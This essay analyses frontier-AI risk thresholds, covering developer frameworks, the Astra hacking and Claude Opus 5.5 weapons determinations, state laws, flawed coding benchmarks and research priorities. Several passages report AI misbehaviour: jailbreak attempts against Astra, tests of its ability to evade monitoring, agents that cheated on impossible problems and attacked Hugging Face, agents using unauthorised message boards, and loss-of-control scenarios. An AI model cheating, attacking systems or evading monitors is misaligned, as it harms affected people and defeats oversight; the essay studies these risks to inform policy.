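The companies that build the most capable AI systems usually decide for themselves which test results are bad enough to act on. Governments have begun to define the harms they worry about, but they mostly leave companies to decide which abilities would make those harms too likely.

### Capability, harm and risk

A threshold can be a level of ability, an amount of damage, or a probability of damage.

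OpenAI has a *capability threshold* for hacking, which a model reaches if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, has a *harm threshold* of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage, in an incident, but it sets no limit on the probability of such incidents. A *risk threshold* combines an amount of harm with a probability. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the UK's Health and Safety Executive proposed that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if it is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

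*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compared AI companies with other industries and found that the companies did not seem to use risk thresholds. Those that had defined what was too risky to release had based the definition on a model's capabilities. A month before the paper appeared, 16 developers had signed commitments at a summit in Seoul to set thresholds for severe risks. Companies have since published safety frameworks, according to Jackson and colleagues.

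A risk threshold directly expresses what people care about, but nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably enough to say whether a model exceeds it. Capabilities are easier to test. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies first decide how much risk is too much, use that to work out which capabilities would be too dangerous, and then base most decisions on capabilities. They think regulators should ultimately decide how much risk is too much.

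Suppose a government will tolerate at most a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 1,000 people and would have failed without AI. If one group attempts such an attack every ten years on average, a model may raise the group's chance of success by no more than one percentage point, because 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Testers then have to find out which test scores correspond to an increase of that size. If intelligence agencies discover that there is an attempt every year, the limit falls to a tenth of a percentage point, even though the government tolerates the same risk as before.

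Laws also use *compute thresholds*, based on the amount of calculation used to train a model. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The amount of calculation is easy to check but is a weak indicator of danger, so these thresholds are mainly useful for deciding which models to examine more closely.

### How three developers draw the line

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, *High* and *Critical*. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches *High* until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model that reaches *Critical* needs safeguards even during development. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists "critical capability levels".

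| Area | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | High: gives novices meaningful help | CB-1: gives people with basic technical training significant help | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| New kinds of weapon | Critical: helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the work without people | CB-2: can replace world-leading specialists | No separate level |
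| AI research | Critical: for example, makes progress five times as fast as in 2024, for months | Doubles the pace of progress, and keeps doing so | Makes AI progress substantially faster than in the past |

OpenAI and Anthropic set similar thresholds for weapons. Both have a lower threshold for models that could help novices make known weapons and a higher one for models that could help experts make new weapons. Their thresholds for AI research differ more. A model that tripled the pace of research would cross Anthropic's threshold without reaching OpenAI's Critical level.

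Google DeepMind's levels for weapons depend on "expected harm", which is a measure of risk, even though they look like capability thresholds. To apply them, its staff have to estimate who would use the model and how often those people would succeed. OpenAI and Anthropic need the same estimates to justify their thresholds, but they make them when they write the definitions. OpenAI also defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars.

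The policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less weight on whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, an independent summary of one of Anthropic's system cards (the reports that developers publish about new models). That makes sense if nearly every new model passes the old tests, but an overall assessment is harder for an outsider to dispute than a finding about whether a model crossed a threshold. An earlier Anthropic risk report includes a "risk-benefit determination", in which Anthropic counts the benefits of its own position as a leading AI company. A company may be right that the world is better off with it at the frontier, but it is not a neutral judge of that.

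Companies can also change the definitions. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the CB-2 threshold used to describe a model that could assist "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The newer wording requires a model to be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes to its policy. The newer wording seems harder to meet, because a model could greatly help a team of experts without being able to replace the best of them. Anthropic may have had good reason to rewrite the threshold, since a vague one is hard to apply. But the change came while its models were getting better at biology, and such changes would be easier to trust if an outside body had to approve them.

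### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and advice from experts. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited "preliminary evidence" that Astra might have reached the Critical level. On 1 September the company announced that it had.

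According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" and turn them into working attacks without human help. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

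Benchmarks provided some of the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into attacks, but OpenAI suspected its training data had included some of the flaws. The company therefore built a second test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had known about.

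According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's security experts also had Astra try to break into a browser and an operating system without hints. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the public version. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's account to full control within 12 hours.

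These experiments show that Astra can defeat at least some well-protected software on its own. The definition sets no number for "many hardened real-world critical systems", so whether Astra has had enough successes is a matter of judgement. The answer was not obvious, because Irregular, the outside company that tested Astra, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI and Irregular may have meant different things by "hardened", or Astra may have had more time and computing power in OpenAI's tests, where up to 64 copies could work together. OpenAI is withholding the names of the products until their makers have fixed the flaws, which is a sensible precaution, but it means that outsiders can't settle this question and that the strongest evidence for the decision is the hardest to check.

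OpenAI made the decision internally. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, oversees the framework and recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership decides whether they are good enough. Irregular tested Astra's hacking, and AISI measured abilities that could help Astra evade monitoring, such as control over what its written reasoning reveals. AISI did not test whether Astra actually evades monitors. Neither organisation had a vote in OpenAI's decision.

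OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" but began releasing it on 3 September, two days after the announcement, because it had concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. This is in effect a second threshold, with no number attached. When attackers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with hacking, the model refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would get past the model's refusals about 59% of the time. Astra has other safeguards too, so the actual chance of success should be much lower. How low it must be depends on how much risk OpenAI is willing to accept.

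### Why Claude Opus 5.5 stayed below CB-2

Three weeks later, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 5.5 could help people make new kinds of chemical or biological weapon. It concluded that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model bases this conclusion largely on a comparison with an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had led Anthropic to place Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic thinks these weaknesses limit how far the model could replace scarce human experts.

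The finding for Opus 5.5 is therefore only as reliable as the finding for Mythos 5.1. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review posted on LessWrong, examined the public evidence and agreed that the earlier model was unlikely to have crossed the threshold. But the reviewers noted that most of the case rested on experts who had worked with the model and found its judgement, ideas or technical guidance lacking. There may have been fewer than ten of these experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. If each expert had a one-in-five chance of noticing a dangerous ability, three experts would all miss it about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), and ten would all miss it about 11% of the time.

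The reviewers also thought that one automated test might have underestimated the model. People had two to three hours to design RNA sequences, while the model had a budget of a million tokens, worth about $50. The reviewers estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. They were most concerned that Anthropic had apparently not asked anyone outside the company to check its conclusion about these weapons, although it had given outsiders access for other risks.

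Outsiders, including METR and a company called Frontier Design, tested Opus 5.5 before its release, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). According to the summary of the system card, external testing supported Anthropic's conclusion about AI research. The summary doesn't mention any such support for the conclusion about weapons.

OpenAI reached a similar verdict on Astra's knowledge of biology, which it placed at High but not Critical, but it relied more on numerical cut-offs. In one of its tests for the Critical level, a model predicts how small changes to a human protein affect what the protein does. OpenAI set the cut-off at 0.60, on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction, and Astra scored 0.40. Astra also fell short on the other three tests. The 0.60 cut-off still depends on judgment, because OpenAI chose it after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside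 experts, and describes setting it as "difficult". The protein is harmless, so someone also had to judge how well the test reflects an ability to design a weapon.

Scoring rules can also decide the result. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, experts' most common answers were right 80% of the time, and OpenAI used that as its cut-off for High. Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly but refused many others. OpenAI cautiously counted the refusals as correct, in case the model could have answered them correctly, and this raised its score to 90%, above the cut-off.

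The two companies also handled doubt differently. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra as soon as it could not rule out the Critical level for hacking. Anthropic admitted in June that its judgement about Mythos 5, the predecessor of Mythos 5.1, was much less clear than for earlier models. It still placed Mythos 5 below CB-2, although it thought that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", according to *Claude Fable 5*, a repost of the company's system card. "We cannot rule it out" and "we think it unlikely" can describe the same evidence, so a company that acts when it cannot rule out a danger will act sooner than one that waits until it no longer thinks the danger unlikely. The companies' practices differed less than their classifications, since Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the expanded biological safeguards it already used for its most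 capable public models.

### Fifty deaths, a thousand, or no number

Under SB 53, a *catastrophic risk* is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

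New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that legislators passed in 2025 defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Amendments in 2026 aligned the definition with California's and lowered the figure for deaths or serious injuries to 50. The shared threshold is convenient for companies that operate in both states, but it is not independent evidence that 50 is the right number, because New York copied it from California.

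The European Union sets no such number. Its AI Act defines *systemic risk* broadly, including serious effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Under the act's 2025 Code of Practice, developers who sign up set their own *acceptance criteria*. For each systemic risk, a developer divides models into tiers, mainly by capability, and explains at which tiers the risk would be acceptable. At least one tier must lie beyond what the current model can do, so that the developer decides in advance what would be worse. The developer must also leave a margin for error. These rules are stricter than California's about how a company decides, but they do not specify how much risk it should accept. Jackson and colleagues add that the code calls for "state of the art" methods of estimating risk without defining them, and that experts disagree about what they are.

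In *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee used a higher threshold for a catastrophe, at least 1,000 deaths in the UK, which it took from the government's scale for national emergencies. The committee thought such a catastrophe unlikely within three years but could not rule it out. It found no agreed warning indicators and asked the government's AI institute to produce some. The companies' thresholds have since served partly as warning indicators, but each company has its own.

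| Definition | Deaths | Money | How likely is too likely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, and New York as amended | More than 50, including serious injuries | More than $1 billion | "Foreseeable and material" |
| House of Lords committee | 1,000 in the UK | Tens of billions of pounds | No limit set |
| OpenAI's "severe harm" | Thousands, including grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars | "Sufficiently" minimized |
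| EU Code of Practice | No number | No number | The developer decides and justifies |
| Extinction | About 8 billion | Not meaningful | No limit set |

The same event can therefore be a catastrophe under one definition and not under another. One of the disasters that OpenAI considered for Astra is an intrusion into the international financial system that costs many billions of dollars. A $20 billion loss would be far above California's minimum but far below the hundreds of billions in OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

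California's definition also leaves out some of the pathways that worry people most. It requires a single incident, so it does not cover Kulveit and colleagues' gradual loss of human power or Kasirzadeh's accumulation of smaller harms, however many people eventually die. Extinction in a single attack would be covered, but SB 53 puts it in the same category as an incident that kills 51 people.

Lawmakers have mostly defined the harm and let companies decide which capabilities are dangerous. SB 53 requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but it does not set those thresholds. A company can therefore comply with the law while using a threshold that its critics think is far too high, though the critics can at least see the threshold and dispute it. (The section "Should regulation wait for better evidence?" covers whether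 such laws are justified.)

### Comparing AI with a nuclear reactor

In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. Spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022, that is

1 − (1 − 0.0038)^(1/78) ≈ 0.00005,

or about 5 in 100,000 a year. US regulators commonly use a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 a year for damage to a reactor's core. On these numbers, AI is half as risky as a reactor that just meets the benchmark. With the AI experts' median of 3%, the yearly figure is about 4 in 10,000, and AI is four times as risky as the reactor.

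Neither comparison is meaningful yet, because the numbers are probabilities of very different events. Core damage often kills no one nearby. About half the core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, and investigators found no detectable effect on public health. After the 1986 Chernobyl accident, the worst reactor accident so far, UN agencies estimated that radiation might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed.

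Suppose, very pessimistically, that every core-damage accident killed 4,000 people. A reactor at the benchmark would then cause an average of 0.4 deaths a year. Extinction would kill 8 billion people, so a chance of 5 in 100,000 a year gives an average of 400,000 deaths a year. Even this crude adjustment for severity reverses the result, because the extinction risk is half as large in probability but a million times as large in average deaths. Kaplan and Garrick would object to multiplying in this way, since an average of 400,000 deaths doesn't describe any year that could actually happen. The average also leaves out the later generations who would never exist.

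The benchmark also applies to a single reactor, while the forecast covers all the world's AI systems together. The world has more than 400 reactors, and if all of them only just met the benchmark, core damage would happen somewhere about once every 25 years. Spreading the forecast risk evenly over the century is misleading, because the superforecasters gave extinction only a one in a million chance before 2030. That is roughly 1 in 8 million a year for this decade, so they expected nearly all the risk to come later.

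The reactor benchmark is also only an indirect statement of how much risk is tolerable. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that reactors should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people living nearby already face, and no more than 0.1% to their risk of fatal cancer. Engineers use the 1 in 10,000 figure as a more practical stand-in for these goals. Regulators therefore first decided how much extra danger people should have to live with, then derived something engineers could calculate. Koessler and colleagues recommend a similar approach for AI, but AI developers have mostly started with something they can test.

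The Health and Safety Executive's threshold does account for severity. A 1 in 5,000 chance each year of fifty deaths averages 0.01 deaths a year. If we apply the same average to 8 billion deaths, the tolerable chance of extinction is about one in 800 billion a year, and the superforecasters' estimate is 40 million times that. The regulator never meant its rule to cover risks this large, and a defender of AI could reply that AI may bring much greater benefits than a chemical plant. But nobody could show by experiment how much extra risk those benefits would justify.

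### What science can settle

There is no shared scale for the danger of AI. The leading developers test for similar abilities, and OpenAI and Anthropic use roughly the same two levels for biological weapons, so their results in that field can be loosely compared. But nobody can convert OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking into a number of expected deaths, or say whether it is more or less dangerous than Anthropic's CB-2. California's threshold of 50 deaths can't be compared with the reactor benchmark without an estimate of how likely those deaths are.

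Better evidence could fix part of this. Researchers can study how often people attempt mass murder with a virus, how much a model raises their chances, and whether a model that predicts how a harmless protein behaves can probably also design a dangerous one. More tests could show whether Astra can break into two well-protected products or two hundred. People with opposite views about AI ought to accept the same answers to these questions.

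Evidence cannot determine how many deaths count as a catastrophe, or how small the chance of one must be. It also can't determine which mistake is worse. A company that wrongly calls a model dangerous annoys its customers and slows useful work. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards may stop legitimate tasks, some with no connection to hacking, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A company that wrongly calls a model safe may contribute to a disaster. If a false alarm costs *C* and a missed danger costs *H*, and *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, precautions are worthwhile when

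p > C / (C + H).

If a missed danger is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the company should act once it is 5% sure that the model is dangerous. If the two are equally bad, it should wait until it is 50% sure. OpenAI's "cannot rule out" standard is closer to the 5% threshold. Two people who agree on how likely the model is to be dangerous can still disagree about when to act, because they give different weight to customers, victims and the value of the work.

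For extinction, *H* is so large that the formula recommends precautions at almost any probability. Carpenter and colleagues had the same difficulty with infinite losses. Some people conclude that risks of this kind shouldn't be placed on a scale at all. Jackson and colleagues describe a tradition, based on the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, in which certain risks are prohibited instead of managed. A ban avoids the argument about how much risk is tolerable, but its drafters would still need a capability threshold to define which AI systems it covers.

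Developers know their models best, so it makes sense to rely on them for much of the evidence. But that knowledge gives them no special authority over how much danger other people should accept, especially since they collect much of the profit while the danger would fall on everyone. Koessler and colleagues are therefore persuasive when they say that regulators should set the tolerable level of risk. Regulators in California, New York and the EU have not yet done so. Adler thinks a 1% chance of extinction is outlandish, but a developer that exceeded it would not break any legal limit on risk in those places.

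## What research must come before standards and benchmarks?

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A *standard* also specifies how to run a test, how to report it and which result is good enough. With a sound standard for dangerous AI, two laboratories working independently could test the same model and reach the same conclusion. OpenAI and Irregular had no such standard for Astra, and it is still unclear whether they meant the same thing by a "hardened" target.

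Bengio and colleagues write that companies and governments already base highly consequential decisions about releasing models partly on benchmarks and similar tests, even though these tests vary widely in quality and it is often hard to judge whether they are valid.

### From a threat to a standard

Suppose a government wants a standard for AI systems that might help criminals shut down a city's water supply. It would need six things, each building on the ones before it.

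1. *An agreed threat model.* Specialists settle who the attackers are, how skilled they are and which pathway they would follow.
2. *The capabilities it depends on.* They work out which steps the attackers could not manage alone, such as writing code to control the pumps.
3. *A valid test.* Testers design tasks that measure those capabilities and little else.
4. *Evidence linking scores to harm.* Researchers find out how much the attackers' chances improve when a model scores 40% on the test instead of 20%.
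5. *A threshold.* A regulator decides how much risk is tolerable and converts it into a score.
6. *A repeatable procedure.* Another laboratory follows the written instructions and gets the same result.

Some of this work exists for the three dangers that developers test for most.

| What a standard needs | Cyberattacks | Biological weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed threat model | Mostly, thanks to a shared catalogue of attackers' techniques | In outline only | No |
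| Capabilities it depends on | Known for many kinds of attack | Partly known, but hands-on skill is hard to separate from written knowledge | Disputed |
| Valid test | For small, weakly defended networks | Many written tests, few laboratory trials | Weak, because a model may recognise the test |
| Evidence linking scores to harm | Very little | Almost none | None |
| Threshold | Each company's own | Each company's own | Each company's own, mostly about AI research |
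| Repeatable procedure | Partly | Slow and expensive to repeat | No |

Cybersecurity is furthest ahead because attacks are common and specialists use the same terms to describe them. Jackson and colleagues recommend starting with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. They say that nothing equivalent exists for biological weapons or loss of control.

In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) tries to supply some of the missing threat models. Chin finds that people mostly describe the danger of extinction in vague terms. The paper sketches step-by-step pathways for six catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks, weapons, and both sudden and gradual loss of control. Each pathway runs from a hazard (for example, a model that knows how to make a biological weapon) through an event (someone releases the weapon) to a consequence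 (mass injury and death). Chin avoids the term "threat modelling" because it implies an attacker, and some AI disasters would not have one. The sketches are one researcher's work rather than an agreed threat model, but specialists can correct them.

Even in cybersecurity, companies often leave important details out of their thresholds. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) gives the example of a threshold for automated attacks on hardened targets. If it does not specify whether the model's user is a novice or an expert, testers may try the model only with novices and underestimate the danger.

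Companies also tend to compare a new model with existing AI models instead of with what people could do without AI. Suppose a company accepts any model that adds no more than 10% to the risk from the previous one. After ten models, the risk could be 2.6 times as high (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6), although every model passed. Comparing each model with what people could do without AI would reveal the increase.

A repeatable procedure also requires testers to have similar access to the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside testers often get little time and limited information, and can use the model only in limited ways. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access. At the lowest, testers get minimal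 background information and can only send requests and read the answers. At the highest, they get comprehensive information about the model and can inspect its inner workings. Two laboratories with different access could follow the same instructions and reach different verdicts, so a standard has to specify the level of access.

Nobody can check a score against an extinction, so a standard would have to address an earlier step on the path to one, such as whether a system can escape its owners' control or keep its own computers running.

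### When the benchmark is wrong

In August 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that became the usual measure of how well AI models can fix software. OpenAI tracks progress in this ability under its Preparedness Framework, although the problems do not test whether a model could help make a weapon or escape human control. Programming should be one of the easier abilities to test, because a computer can check whether the repaired program works.

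Each problem is a real fault in a public program. The model receives the code and a description of the fault, changes the code, and succeeds if the new code passes a set of hidden tests. Three engineers separately reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems before OpenAI chose the final 500.

The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the hidden tests required details that the description did not mention. For example, one problem's tests reject every solution that lacks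 a function called "get_annotation", a name the model would have to guess. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that were hard for o3, where flaws were most likely. But the 82 flawed problems are still 16% of the benchmark's 500. If nobody could pass those 82 honestly and the rest were sound, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. If a regulator had set a danger threshold at 85%, no model could have reached it honestly, however capable it was.

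Some models passed nearly impossible problems anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31, and its written reasoning on one showed that it knew about a later version of the program. All the leading models OpenAI tested could recall the official solution or exact wording of some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identification code. Bad tests therefore lowered the scores and memory raised them, and nobody could tell from the total how large either effect was.

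OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which it then also audited. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An AI-assisted review judged 27.4% of the tasks to be broken, and human engineers judged 34.1% to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Some of the broken tasks are too easy, not too hard, because their tests check only part of what the model was supposed to do. This may help explain how a model could pass 80% of the tasks when about 30% are broken.

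Benchmark quality has to come first because later research depends on it. If researchers use a flawed benchmark to study how scores relate to real attacks, they may find no relationship where one exists, or mistake memorised answers for skill. Flaws can also cause harm directly. Impossible problems in a benchmark first led the agents that attacked Hugging Face to look for ways to cheat.

OpenAI suggests having specialists write new problems privately, so that models can't learn the answers in training. AI models can also help find flaws in benchmarks, though the engineers who reviewed SWE-Bench Pro found more than the automated review did. Neither method reveals a model's hidden abilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that a system could behave worse than anything testers find. It calls for research into how to infer rare or suppressed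 abilities, and says that better tests of dangerous capabilities may be critical within months.

### What 22 specialists want to find out

Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance to discuss what is still needed to get from a test score to an estimate of harm. The discussion mainly covered cyberattacks, weapons and some forms of loss of control. Jackson and colleagues sort the open questions into five groups and list research that could help soon.

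| Group | An unsettled question | Research they give priority |
|---|---|---|
| Structure of the risk model | Which kind of diagram suits which risk? | Common rules for reporting test results, and benchmarks designed for particular scenarios |
| Scope and detail | How many scenarios are enough? | Ways to tell whether an estimate is a minimum, a central figure or a maximum |
| Evidence | Who should convert test scores into probabilities? | Trying superforecasters alongside specialists, and checking whether language models can do the job |
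| Validation and updating | How can anyone check a model of a disaster that has never happened? | Quality measures adapted from other fields, and experiments that check one part of a model |
| Governance | Who should build the risk models, and who should check them? | Independent reviewers, legal protection for people who disclose dangers, and shared data on incidents |

They do not rank the questions, but their discussion implies an order. Analysts must decide what a risk model is for before they choose its structure, which is hard to change later. Someone setting a threshold needs an estimate that errs on the high side. Someone choosing between protective measures may need much less. If one risk model puts the yearly damage from an attack at $10 million and another at $500 million, the models are useless for setting a limit. But if both show that better passwords help more than staff training,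 a company can still act on that.

Common rules for reporting test results should come before most of the work with experts. Jackson and colleagues note that experts struggle to give informed estimates when they have no data, and that results from different companies are hard to compare. Analysts should also wait for data before adding detail to their models, because a diagram with 50 guessed probabilities looks more accurate than one with five but may be less accurate.

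Jackson and colleagues think the most important task in the near term is to set up institutions that let people build, check and revise risk models. They want the organisations that audit developers to be separate from those that advise them. Setting up institutions first makes sense for incident data, which companies may not share without legal protection. It is less convincing for validation, because an independent reviewer with nothing to compare an estimate with can find errors in the arithmetic but can't tell whether the estimate is right. Validation experiments should therefore not wait until the institutions exist.

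*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) separates questions on which experts have not reached a consensus from those that challenge traditional risk management itself. The first group includes how to keep tests valid and reproducible as AI systems improve. The second includes how far decisions about risk can rely on capability tests, so agreement among testers would not be enough to answer that question.

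### The missing studies

Researchers most urgently need to measure how much harm people do without AI, because the chance to do so is disappearing. Suppose a country records 100 serious cyberattacks one year and 150 the next. If 30 of the first year's attacks were possible only because of AI, the baseline is 70 rather than 100, and AI may account for up to 80 of the second year's attacks rather than up to 50. Jackson and colleagues warn that once nobody can separate out the attacks made without AI, researchers will have to rely on uplift trials.

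These trials need to be much larger than the existing ones. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, 6.6% of the novices without AI completed the core tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, researchers would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part. They could reduce the delay between testing and publication by keeping a trial running and adding a new group for each major model. Each time, they would also need a new group without AI, because the internet changes too.

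Researchers also need to check whether scores predict what happens outside the test. Security companies already break into clients' networks with permission to find weaknesses. If ten AI models attempted the same kind of work under supervision, researchers could see whether the models with the best benchmark scores also broke into the most networks. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing risk models in a similar way, by comparing one part of a model's forecast with the result of a trial before adding that result to the model. Analysts have to make the forecast before they see the result, or they will be tempted to adjust it to fit.

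None of these studies would show how often AI contributes to real attacks. Researchers need reports of actual incidents to learn that, and existing reports are poor. Estimates of the damage vary greatly between sources, and developers have reason to publicise successes and keep quiet about failures.

Aviation provides a precedent. Airlines hesitated to give safety data directly to their regulator, so NASA set up a reporting system as a trusted third party. Participants in the workshop wanted a similar independent body for AI, along with legal protection for anyone who reports a danger in good faith. They also suggested releasing general findings widely but giving the details only to trusted specialists, because a full account of a successful attack could help the next attacker. Such a body might usefully have collected what OpenAI saw months before the agents' attack on Hugging Face, when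 agents were using unauthorised message boards. Other developers could then have checked for the same behaviour.

### Evidence that would change both sides' minds

New data will not settle the dispute about extinction risk if each side interprets it differently. METR (2025) found significant disagreement about what tests of AI's ability to do AI research imply. It worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot study to find out where experts disagree most. It would help if sceptics and people worried about extinction said in advance which events would change their minds.

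In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to identify events that would change forecasts of extinction risk from AI. Between May 2022 and October 2023, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. They asked each for the probability that AI would cause the world's population to fall below 5,000 before 2100, and which plausible events would greatly change that estimate. The answers formed a branching "tree", since one event could depend on another. The researchers turned these events into 75 forecasting questions with rules for judging the answers, and asked eight superforecasters how likely each event was and how it would change their estimate of extinction risk.

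They ranked the events by *value of information*, which measures how much someone expects to learn from finding out whether an event happens. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, define it as

VOI = H(p) − q H(p₁) − (1 − q) H(p₀).

Here *p* is the person's current probability of extinction and *q* is the probability of the event. The person's estimate will become *p₁* if the event happens and *p₀* if it does not. *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest at a probability of 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%:

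H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x).

Dividing the value of information by *H*(*p*) compares the event with the most informative thing anyone could learn, which is whether extinction happens.

An event that would greatly change someone's estimate of extinction risk is of little use as an indicator if it is very unlikely to happen. Suppose someone puts the risk at 10%. She thinks a certain event is 20% likely, and would raise her estimate to 30% if it happened and lower it to 5% if it did not. Learning whether it happens has about 14% of the maximum value. A second event would raise her estimate to 90% but has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. Its value is about 0.5% of the maximum, because it almost certainly won't happen and she would learn almost nothing from its absence.

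The superforecasters rated these events the most informative:

| Event | Share of the maximum value |
|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% |
| By 2030, AI systems shut many people out of something important, such as their money, voting or travel | 3.55% |
| Deep learning, the main method behind current AI, reaches a stated level of revenue | 1.68% |
| By 2050, developers have to try to disable or destroy a costly AI system that has sought power | 1.59% |
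| By 2030, virus experts judge extinction-level pathogens to be feasible and fairly cheap | 1.37% |

McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the popular ones, the best of which was worth only 0.28% as much as knowing the answer. The interviews were a better way to find indicators, but even the best indicator was worth only about 6% as much as knowing the answer.

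The experts, who were highly concerned about AI, valued questions about whether researchers had succeeded in aligning AI systems, but the superforecasters mostly did not. Both groups valued questions about concrete harm, so those are the most promising for changing minds on both sides. However, the most informative event on the list is a catastrophe that would kill a great many people, so it is of little use as an early indicator.

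The question about pathogens can be resolved without a disaster. It resolves positively if at least 60% of a panel of experts agree that, within 70 years, people will probably be able to create a pathogen that could threaten human extinction, and at least 30% agree that creating it would probably cost less than $5 million. Researchers could ask virologists this now, and the answer would also help with the threat model for biological weapons.

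Eight forecasters are too few to support firm conclusions about which events matter most. Some at first gave contradictory answers, rating extinction together with an indicator as more likely than extinction alone. People may also be wrong about how they will react to future evidence. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking participants again once the 2030 questions have answers, to see whether their estimates have moved as they predicted. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a public series of questions, already lets anyone forecast four of the most informative indicators.

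Finding good indicators through interviews takes a lot of work, and AI has not yet made it easy. Dai and colleagues gave eight language models 293 questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events. For each question, a model had to suggest something that would become known within a 30-day period and shift people's expectations. The researchers measured how far the market price moved when it became known. The best models did only slightly better than a comparison using randomly chosen moments. Nobody can check indicators of extinction in quite this way, because a market could not pay the people who correctly bet on extinction.

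### What standards bodies have written

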